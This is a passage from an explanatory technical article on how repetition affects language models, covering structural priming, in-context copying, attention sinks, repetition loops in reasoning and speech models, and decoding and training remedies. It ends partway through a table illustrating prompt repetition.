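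Entrainment from false statements fell steeply with model size in the models Kukreja and colleagues tested but rose slightly in those Liu and Chu tested. The models come from different families, and one group measured the logit of a single word while the other measured the log-probability of a whole sentence. Running both measurements on the same models would show which difference explains the conflicting results.

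### Repeated structure

English has two common ways to describe a transfer: "The guest threw the pot to the lady" and "The guest threw the lady the pot". People who have just heard one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in language models. They compared the probability of a target sentence $T_X$ with structure $X$ after two primes that have the same content but different structures:

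$$PE = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

For example, the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" followed either "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" or "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The target shares no words with either prime, so entrainment cannot favor one prime over the other. In GPT-2 Large, the prime with the matching structure made the target more likely in 65.4% of cases for targets of this form and 72.1% for the form without a preposition. The figures were 60.5% for active targets and 81.0% for passive ones. The passive figure may include some entrainment, because passive primes and targets both contain "by".

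Shared words made the priming effect much stronger. Repeating only small words such as "the" and "to" gave the largest increase for two of the four sentence structures, though repeating such words has little effect in people. Nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", weakened the effect and reversed it for two structures. The effect in models therefore depends on words and meaning as well as grammar.

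Priming was no more consistent in newer models. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) tested models with about 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral. Only 26% to 38% of the sentences showed priming for both forms used to describe a transfer. In the rest, at least one form became less likely after a matching prime.

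Part of this imbalance comes from the measure. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words, and over those words any gain for one structure is by definition a loss for the other. When the researchers counted only the words after those four, the correlation between the two scores in Llama-2-Chat weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. The most consistent priming appeared one word after the sentences diverge, at "to" in the first and the third "the" in the second.

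Jumelet and colleagues also found that rarer, more surprising primes have a stronger effect, as they do in people. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes a theory that would explain this, in which the context shifts the model's predictions in proportion to how wrong they were. If that is correct, a second prime with the same structure should add less than the first, because the first has already made that structure less surprising.

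Sinclair and colleagues tested primes of one to five matching sentences, each with different words, and found that the effect grew steadily with the number of sentences. However, they compared every context with a single sentence of the other structure. Five short sentences built from the same template could make a sixth more likely whatever its structure, so some of the increase may be unrelated to grammar. Five sentences of the other structure would have been a fairer comparison.

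These experiments score sentences that the researchers wrote. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) reports that structural priming also occurs when models write their own continuations. The continuations that repeated the structure were also closer to the context in wording and meaning, but the experiment does not establish which caused the other.

### From one copy to twenty

Exact repetition has a much larger effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" and measured the probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after the next "Answer is". It rose from 0.03 to almost 1.0. They then repeated 3,000 sentences ten times each, a third from Wikipedia, a third from books, and a third made of random words. Repetition greatly raised the sentences' probability in all eleven models, which had 125 million to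 65 billion parameters. Even the probability of the random strings rose from near zero to close to 1.0.

Each new copy here begins with the same words as the old ones, so induction heads can find a match. To see how much of the sentence has to stay the same, the researchers kept only some tokens from copy to copy and replaced the rest with random ones. When they kept two adjacent tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 after several copies. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 0.2, almost regardless of the distance. It also rose somewhat when they kept only one token. Entrainment can explain this last increase, but the basic induction rule cannot, because it needs the preceding token to match.

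The effect was stronger in larger models, especially for non-adjacent tokens. Kukreja and colleagues likewise found that larger models are more prone to copy meaningless material.

Yan and colleagues attribute the effect to the training data. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, they found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. An article that has used the word "volcano" five times is probably about volcanoes, so a model that predicts such text well has to raise the probability of repeated words. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a similarity between the trend in the text and the trend in the model's predictions. A direct test would be to train a model on text without this property and see whether the effect disappears.

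The same tendency helps models use examples. When a prompt contains solved multiple-choice questions, the repeated option letters and the repeated word "Answer:" lead the model to reply with a letter. In LLaMA-65B, this worked just as well after researchers replaced the content of the example questions and options with random text. But a model can also pick up an accidental pattern. After several examples that all had the answer "True", the same model answered "True" when asked whether a sentence about falling revenue in Finland was positive.

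### The same copies, read one clause later

In all of Yan and colleagues' tests, the model has to continue the repeated pattern. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) asked whether more copies still help the model predict the word when it has to use it in a new sentence. The prompt repeated a noun between 1 and 30 times. The model then made its prediction either directly after the last copy or after a period and a new clause, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

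Directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and leveled off at about 20 copies, as expected. Wang tested this on only three models. Wang also measured the probability one clause later, on 13 models, and there it usually rose and then fell as copies were added. The table shows the average over all nouns for some of these 13 models.

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies |
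|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 0.668 | 0.372 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

In Qwen2.5-14B, increasing the number of copies from 3 to 30 reduced the probability by about 70%. The decline was modest in other models, and SmolLM2-1.7B showed none. Neither size nor instruction tuning explains the differences.

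Wang's main statistic makes the result look more uniform than it is. For each noun, it measures the drop from the highest probability at any number of copies from 1 to 30 to the probability at 30 copies, as a fraction of the highest. This number cannot be negative, because 30 copies is one of the options for the highest value, so random fluctuation alone would produce a positive average. Wang reports a drop reliably above zero in all 13 models and, in a test of Spanish, Chinese, German and French, in all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence frame, but nearly any data would give that result. The average curves, which are more informative, peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of the 42 combinations.

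Wang's comparison of 3 and 30 copies in four models avoids the problem because it does not pick the best value for each model. Cutting the copies from 30 to 3 raised the noun's probability by 0.059 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.034 in ModernBERT-large. In Qwen2.5-7B the increase of 0.015 was within the margin of error, and in OLMo-2-7B the probability fell by 0.015. The reversal is therefore real in some models, but it begins at different numbers of copies and may not occur in all of them.

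### What causes the decline

Using the same four models, Wang removed the 30 copies or replaced them with other text. The noun's probability was below 0.001 with no copies, with random words of the same total length, or with "table" repeated 30 times. With words related in meaning, it was between 0.012 and 0.031, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 for the 30 copies. The related words also raised the combined probability of the noun's synonyms to between 0.10 and 0.32. Semantic priming therefore made the noun and its synonyms more likely, while exact repetition mainly raised the probability of the noun itself.

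Wang concludes that exact repetition, not prompt length, causes the rise and fall. The replacements support this for the rise, since the noun became likely only if it was in the prompt. They don't settle what causes the fall, because none of them kept a few copies of the noun and added other words. If the probability fell just as far with three copies followed by 27 unrelated words, length or distance would be enough to explain the fall.

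Wang also measured the share of attention that went to the copies when the model made its prediction. As the number of copies increased from 3 to 30, their combined share rose from about 11% to 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 6% to 29% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3% to 24% in OLMo-2-7B. If every copy had the same attention score and nothing else changed, the shares at 30 copies would be about 55%, 39% and 24%. The measured growth is therefore close to or below what the softmax alone would produce, so no special mechanism is needed to explain it.

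The copies received more attention, yet the noun became less likely. Attention determines how much information flows from a position, but how later layers use that information can change. For example, a suppression head attends to a repeated word and lowers its logit. A model might also treat three mentions of a noun as a sign of the topic but thirty as a list or a glitch, after which a normal sentence could be about anything. Wang did not intervene on the attention pattern, so both explanations remain guesses.

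### One token repeated hundreds of times

At hundreds of copies, the model can also lose information about everything else in the prompt. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that as a sequence grows, adding one more copy of its last token changes the final representation less and less. They call this representational collapse, and it is similar to the limit that Guo and colleagues found for long runs of one letter. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades with distance.

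Suppose the text before a repeated token has as much total attention weight as ten copies of that token. Ten copies then get 50% of the attention, and an eleventh raises this to 52.4%. With 100 copies, the share is 90.9%, and one more raises it to 91.0%. In bfloat16, a number format that many models use to save memory, 90.9% and 91.0% both round to 0.9102. If the copies are otherwise identical, the model produces the same output for 100 copies as for 101.

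In Google's Gemma 7B, the representations of two strings of ones that differed by a single digit became almost indistinguishable at about 50 digits. When the digits varied, this happened only in longer strings. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct.

The researchers also gave Gemini 1.5, a much larger Google model, a string of ones with a zero at the end and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the string was about 300 digits long. It did better when the zero came first, which fits another part of their analysis, in which information from an early token can reach the final position through every token in between, while information from the last token has only one route. Adding the hint "It's not necessarily a 1, check carefully" also helped considerably, so the model must still have had access to the zero in at least some of the cases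 it had got wrong. Complete collapse therefore cannot explain all of the errors.

Models can also miscount repeated words without a collapse of attention. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined five small Llama and Qwen models that failed at this task. Their attention was spread over the list almost exactly as evenly when they failed as in a condition where they succeeded.

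### When every copy looks like the first token

Long runs of one token can also make a model produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is normally the first token of a text. Attention heads that find no relevant token, such as induction heads without a match, attend to the sink with little effect on the output.

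The model starts by identifying the first token. In Llama-2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can't do this because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so it gets a distinctive representation. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that representation by adding very large values to it, and these values attract attention in later layers.

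This method fails on a long run of identical tokens. By the end of the run, nearly every token a head can attend to is a copy of the current one, so the result is much like that for a token standing alone. The neurons then mark the copies as first tokens too, and all of them become sinks. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found the same pattern in two other models, Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, where every position in repeated-token input behaved like a sink.

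The number of copies needed to turn a token into a sink ranged from 450 in the original 7-billion-parameter Llama to 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Repetition alone is not sufficient, since some tokens, including "dust" and "Another", did not become sinks in Llama-2. Exact repetition is not always necessary either. In Llama-2, the same heads process certain groups of tokens, and different tokens from one group can also trigger the neurons.

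When the researchers switched off the neurons, the abnormally large values disappeared from both the repeated tokens and the true first token, which shows that the neurons cause those values. The researchers also tried blocking the neurons everywhere except at the first token. This stopped the model from producing unrelated text in the examples they tried and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than 2 points, but they did not measure how often it works.

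Yona and colleagues also wanted to know why prompts that repeat a word sometimes make models reveal their training data. After 50 repetitions of "as", the research model Pythia-12B wrote a passage about 3D printing that paraphrases rather than copies a page in its training set. The researchers acknowledge they can't explain how attention sinks would lead to a leak.

### Where more copies still mean more effect

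The claim that more copies have more effect holds best when the model is continuing the repeated text. After ten copies of a sentence, models of very different sizes can predict the rest from its opening words with near certainty. Gains must shrink as the probability approaches one, so the tenth copy adds much less than the second. For repeated grammar, the evidence covers only one to five sentences, and the size of the increase is uncertain because the comparison was unequal.

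More copies of a word do not always make it more likely to appear later. In most of Wang's models, a noun was more likely to appear in a new sentence after ten or fewer copies than after thirty. The probability fell even though the copies' share of attention kept growing. With hundreds of copies of one token, another copy may make no difference at all, because the model may no longer distinguish $n$ copies from $n+1$.

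## Why models fall into repetition loops

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put the repeated text into the prompt. A language model can also produce repeated text itself, because its output enters the context. If a model writes a sentence twice, the second copy makes a third more likely, and the third makes a fourth more likely still. A repetition loop occurs when this feedback keeps the model writing the same or nearly the same text.

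*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A model continuing an encyclopedia article about a lunar crater wrote a plausible sentence about the crater's age and another about its location, then repeated the second over and over. People almost never write like this. In Wikitext-103, the model's training set of Wikipedia articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

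### Self-reinforcement

The model in this example used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. To see why this leads to loops, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times and fed the result to a transformer with 750 million parameters. For the $n$-th repetition $s^n$ of a sentence with $L$ tokens, they calculated the average token probability:

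$$TP(s^n) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_{n,l} \mid s^0, \dots, s^{n-1}, x_{n,1}, \dots, x_{n,l-1})$$

Here $s^0$ is the original sentence and $x_{n,l}$ is the $l$-th token of the $n$-th repetition. They also used two other measures:

- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the original sentence.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that are more probable than before and are also the model's top choice.

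With one earlier copy in the context, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than the first time. All three measures then rose with the number of copies until they leveled off. The researchers call this the self-reinforcement effect. Yan and colleagues later found the same rise in larger models. For sentences that were probable to begin with, the measures rose faster and leveled off higher. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model's own output is especially likely to start a loop.

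Small differences in these probabilities greatly affect how long a loop lasts. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the model copies each one with probability 0.99. It then completes another copy with probability $q = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. If $q$ stays constant, the expected number of further complete copies is $q/(1-q)$, or about 4.5. With a probability of 0.999 per token, the expected number is about 49. Real loops can last longer because the probability rises with each copy.

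Random sampling always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, but greedy decoding stays in it once the copied token is always the most likely one, even at a probability of only 0.4. The winner rate is therefore the best of the three measures for predicting whether a greedy loop will continue.

Self-reinforcement explains why loops last. It doesn't explain where the tendency comes from, or why a model repeats a sentence the first time.

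### Repetition in the training data

One explanation is that models learn to repeat from their training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition with a score called rep-2:

$$\text{rep-2} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different word pairs}}{\text{total number of word pairs}}$$

A text's repetition score is the share of its word pairs (two adjacent words) that repeat an earlier pair. "The cat saw the cat" has four pairs, and the last repeats the first, so its score is 25%. The researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by this score, split each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold. Well-written training text without loops can also have this effect, since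 ordinary prose repeats names and set phrases.

Repetitive texts may differ from others in subject and style, so sorting alone doesn't prove that repetition is the cause. The researchers therefore used repetition dropout, which randomly blocks attention to repeated word sequences during training. The resulting models repeated themselves much less. This is causal evidence, but it is compatible with explanations based on the network's circuits. Blocking attention to repeated words also reduces a model's training in copying, so it may work by weakening induction heads.

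Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Llama-2-7B's text had a rep-2 score of 47.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with a score of 5.5%, lowered this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on instruction data made from Wikipedia articles, with a score of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't prevent loops by itself. The two datasets also differ in ways other than repetition, which may explain some of the difference in results. Increasing model size helped only up to a point. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

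### Copying circuits

Another explanation blames the attention heads that copy earlier text. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argue that loops begin when induction heads dominate the output. They first estimated each head's importance for copying. They gave the model a text with the word to be copied replaced by a random one, inserted the head's output from the intact text, and measured how much of the lost logit returned. The top 2% of heads counted as induction heads. Their "toxicity ratio" at step $t$ is these heads' share of the total importance:

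$$\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{induction}} |I_h^{(t)}|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |I_h^{(t)}|}$$

According to the theory, once this ratio exceeds a threshold set at 0.65, it tends not to fall again, because the heads extend the pattern that activates them. The proof is informal and mostly restates this idea.

Wang and colleagues asked five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually wrote too many copies, and the excess was much larger at higher targets. With rare tokens, they often stopped too early. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models weren't simply miscounting, because most errors were in the same direction. But miscounting can also cause errors mostly in one direction. The transformers that Guo and colleagues analyzed keep writing when they can't distinguish $k$ copies from $k+1$.

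Better evidence comes from changing the network. When Doan and colleagues switched off the strongest induction heads, repetition fell sharply, so these heads contribute to loops. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating internal features associated with repetition made models repeat themselves more. The effect was strongest in GPT-2 Small and weaker in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

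The parts of the network involved in repetition may differ between models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers that contain induction heads with those that contain neurons active during repetition. In Gemma-2B, some layers had many of both. In a Pythia model and a LLaMA model, the two sets of layers did not closely match.

### The same loop from different prompts

Even within one model, identical loops can arise in different ways. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of these prompts led to repetition. For each loop, the researchers then made a second prompt containing only the repeated sequence, written twice. Both prompts produced the same loop.

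After the ordinary prompts, the model was confident from the first cycle, whereas after the artificial ones its confidence started low and rose as the loop continued. Some attention heads supported the loop in both cases, but one head in layer 8 did so only after ordinary prompts and one in layer 10 only after artificial prompts. Some heads also opposed the artificial loops, but none significantly opposed the ordinary ones.

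The difference in confidence arises partly because the researchers kept only ordinary prompts that had already led to a loop. They also estimated each head's contribution by translating its output into token scores, without switching any heads off. The evidence for separate mechanisms is therefore only suggestive. After ordinary prompts, the shared heads became fully active only when the text already contained two copies. This fits a combined explanation well, in which something else may start these loops and copying heads may then sustain them.

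### Models trained on the same text

If training text alone determined how a model repeats, models trained on the same text should behave alike. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models by giving each one 96 random pairs of tokens. The model predicted the token that followed each pair, then kept predicting the next token from only the last two. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of the starting pairs ended in a single token that repeated forever.

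Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Among those with 125 to 169 million parameters, Pythia ended in such a token from 43% of starts and GPT-Neo from 5%, while RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers, never did. The gap between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted across sizes, with rates of 37% to 80% for Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and no more than about 5% for GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion. Most of these models reached the line-break token more often than any other, but Pythia then kept repeating it, while GPT-Neo usually went on to other tokens.

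The census shows that training text and model size together don't determine this form of repetition. It can't identify what does, because the models also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and other respects. It also doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and measured the result. Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia with a version trained after near-duplicate texts were removed and found little difference, 46% against 43%. However, the second model was trained on its smaller collection for about one and a half passes, which put some repetition back into its training data.

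The test is also very different from normal use. When the models could use the last 16 tokens instead of two, four of the six no longer had any self-repeating tokens. The census therefore can't be used to predict which models are most likely to repeat whole sentences.

### Reasoning models

Loops became less common as instruction-tuned models improved, but reappeared in reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. It counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped with greedy decoding, and adding randomness reduced the looping.

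Smaller models looped more. Among Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its output, 76% of responses looped at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a "student" distilled from the larger "teacher" QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning. The student's much smaller size could explain part of the gap, but size can't be the only cause, since the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model looped far more often than QwQ-32B.

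Harder problems usually led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it.

To show how errors in learning can cause loops, the researchers trained small transformers to find their way through a graph. A start node leads to a root, which branches into five paths, one of which ends at the goal. At each step, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

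The difficulty lies at the root, where the model has to look ahead to the end of each path to choose correctly. If it can't tell the five exits apart, it divides the 0.7 among them and gives each one 0.14. Returning to the start is now the most probable step, so the model walks back and forth between the start and the root. In general, this happens when

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the easy step in the training data and $n$ is the number of options the model can't distinguish. With $p = 0.3$, three such options are enough.

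A transformer with 85 million parameters behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, while picking an exit at random would succeed in 20%. It hardly looped on graphs with shorter paths, where the right exit is easier to learn.

Something similar happened in a real response when OpenThinker3-1.5B, working on a problem about pairs of letters, began to restate endlessly that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it five times with greedy decoding. Only the student looped, and it did so every time. They then sampled 50 random continuations from each model, and GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but only 1 of the student's. This is a single problem, but it fits the explanation that a model repeats an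 easy step when it gives the useful next step too little probability.

Loops can also occur when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks picked one of the five exits at random and started again if it was wrong. The trained model slightly favored some exits, and its favorites tended to stay the same from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same wrong exits and reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% with random sampling. Self-reinforcement can't be the whole explanation, because the second-ranked exit, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits.

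The graph task also shows how self-reinforcement can come from the training data. The researchers made 0.1% of the training walks loop forever between the start and the root. These walks were too rare to noticeably change the model's behavior at the beginning of a walk, but once the model had started to loop, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Without those walks in the training data, that probability stayed about the same. A few loops in the training data can therefore teach a model to continue a loop even if they hardly affect how often it starts one.

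### Loops of numbers and loops of statements

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open models and several commercial ones on 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Numerical loops, in which a model repeats a cycle of digits, occurred in all types of models. Statement loops, in which a model repeats sentences, occurred in 4% to 45% of the open reasoning models' responses, but in less than 3% of those from open base and instruction-tuned models.

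Duan and colleagues found no clear relationship between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of the conflict. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1 | 37.1 |
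| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |

Larger models in both families produced fewer statement loops, but not fewer numerical loops. The best commercial models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped in 5% to 7% of responses, and nearly all of those loops were numerical. Both models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current models.

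In statement loops, the meaning began to repeat before the wording did. Duan and colleagues sorted a model's sentences into 200 groups according to its internal representations. Shortly before a loop, the model was already cycling through the same few groups, although it still worded each sentence differently. Exact copying can't explain this stage, which looks more like the restarts in the graph task, where a model keeps returning to the same failed step. Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became more frequent and received more of the model's attention just before a loop. Duan and colleagues call this a key driver of loops, but they didn't test whether removing the words would prevent them, so the words may only be a sign that the model is stuck.

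### Attention during a loop

In the model that Duan and colleagues examined most closely, attention went mainly to the first tokens and the most recent 128. As the loop continued, the repeated text received a growing share. Some of this growth is expected because each new copy adds tokens that can receive attention.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that some attention heads stay fixed on a short stretch of recent text during a loop. It argues that the KV cache stabilizes the loop by preserving the repeated tokens' keys and values. But an ordinary cache can't be a separate cause, because it only stores what the model would otherwise recompute from the same text.

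Discarding cache entries to save memory can make loops more likely. One common method, H2O, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. During a loop these are often the repeated ones, so H2O may discard the varied text that could help the model break out of the loop. On one set of prompts designed to cause loops, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 93.5% of cases with a full cache and 99.8% with H2O. Because the model looped so often even with a full cache, discarding entries was at most a minor cause here.

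Speech models make it easier to separate self-reinforcement from problems with the cache. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only about the last four minutes of a conversation in their cache. The researchers played each model one side of 40 recorded conversations for up to an hour. Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of runs and PersonaPlex in 90%. Both also produced gibberish in every run and often went silent for long periods.

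Enlarging the cache delayed silence and gibberish roughly in proportion to its size, but it did not delay repetition in the same way. The researchers also inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the model's recent output. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. This is direct evidence that repetition in speech reinforces itself.

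The cache still had some influence on repetition. Keeping the cache's first entry, which these models normally discard after four minutes, stopped the gibberish and raised the share of Moshi runs without repetition from 35% to 90%.

### Changing how the model picks a token

The simplest remedy for loops is to sample at a higher temperature, which gives the model more chances to leave the loop. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a low temperature favors the top choice, and temperature 0 means greedy decoding. Suppose the model has only two options at each token of the 20-token sentence, and copies with probability 0.99 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds of copying each token rise from 99:1 to 9,801:1, and the expected number of further copies of the sentence rises from 4.5 to about 490.

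A higher temperature also makes the model pick unlikely tokens where the most likely one was right, and it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. In a version of the graph task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong exits, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. In tests by Duan and colleagues, numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1.

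A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have appeared recently. The standard version, which Kim and colleagues adapted for speech, uses a number $\rho$ greater than 1:

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\rho & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ \rho\, z_i & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\rho = 1.2$, a logit of 12 becomes 10, which divides the token's odds by about 7.4 if nothing else changes. If the best unused token has a logit of 7, the model still continues the loop under greedy decoding. The penalty doesn't grow with the number of copies, while self-reinforcement may keep raising the original logit. A larger $\rho$ would break the loop, but it would also make necessary repetition even less likely, such as variable names in a program, the names of a report's subjects, and digits in a long calculation.

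In speech models, the penalty can also replace repetition with silence, because making recently used words less likely makes silence tokens relatively more likely. Kim and colleagues therefore raised the logits of all words to restore their combined probability, and made silence less likely when it had lasted too long. These changes, together with keeping the first cache entry, reduced repetition from 65% to 0% of runs in Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% in PersonaPlex. Long silences still occurred in 47.5% of PersonaPlex runs, though most ended within another minute.

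### Training against loops

Training can weaken self-reinforcement itself. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificial texts that consisted of one sentence repeated many times, mixed with normal training. For each token in a repeated sentence, the model tried to minimize

$$-\log\left(1 - \left|P(x_{n,l}) - \lambda P^*(x_{n-1,l})\right|\right),$$

where $P(x_{n,l})$ is the token's probability in the current copy and $P^*(x_{n-1,l})$, which the training step treats as fixed, is its probability in the previous one. This is smallest when the current probability is $\lambda$ times the previous one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. The model thus learns that each further copy should be less likely than the last.

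The method, called DITTO, reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text. It penalizes only whole repeated sentences, so it should do less harm to names and set phrases than a penalty on every recent token. But it could make a model worse at writing texts that repeat whole sentences for good reason, such as songs with a chorus, legal forms and computer logs. Repetition dropout might do broader damage, because it interferes with learning from any repeated phrase. Both methods require additional training and access to the model's weights.

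For reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues suggest changing the examples a student model learns from. In the graph task without a hard choice, they made the training walks slightly less likely to repeat an exit. Loops under greedy decoding disappeared, and the model always reached the goal. In real reasoning, it is much harder to decide what counts as a repeated option.

### Removing the repeated text from the cache

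The LoopGuard method deletes repeated text from the KV cache, the model's working memory. It monitors the output for low variety, high compressibility and a series of very confident predictions, and makes the deletion if at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text and some of the recent text that wasn't part of the loop.

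Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this on two small models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, using prompts designed to cause loops. The method cut the share of looping responses from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because its detector uses the same limits for variety and compressibility as the test's definition of a loop, and the test counts a response as a loop only if it runs almost to the maximum length. The results also don't show whether the text after an intervention was correct.

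Deleting entries can remove information that the model still needs, especially if the repetition was legitimate, as in a long table that repeats the same field names in every row. On a separate test of questions about long documents, the models scored 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with a full cache, so the deletions did no overall harm there. LoopGuard can also miss loops that repeat the same meaning in different words.

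The timing of the deletions matters. Pruning the cache constantly still left 79.8% of responses looping, and acting on confidence alone left 35.4%, compared with 1.3% for the full method. Duan and colleagues tried to detect statement loops even earlier, from changes in the model's internal representations. Their detector caught 64% to 76% of loops and, in most models, did so an average of about 40 to 50 sentences before the wording began to repeat. It also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal responses. If 5% of all responses looped, and a detector caught 74% of loops with a 30% false-alarm rate, nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but not if it cuts off the model's reasoning.

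## Why giving the prompt twice can improve answers

Repetition can also improve a model's answers. In prompt repetition, a user or program gives the model the whole prompt twice, word for word, before it answers. The main explanation for the benefit is the causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones.

### What the second copy adds

Suppose a prompt is four tokens long, "lime plum which sour". The first two tokens are options, and the last two ask a question about them. If the prompt is given twice, the model processes eight positions. In the attention matrix below, each row is a position, and a 1 means that position can attend to the token in that column.

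| | lime (1st) | plum (1st) | which (1st) | sour (1st) | lime (2nd) | plum (2nd) | which (2nd) | sour (2nd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lime (1st) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plum (1st) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| which (1st) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sour (1st) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lime (2nd) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
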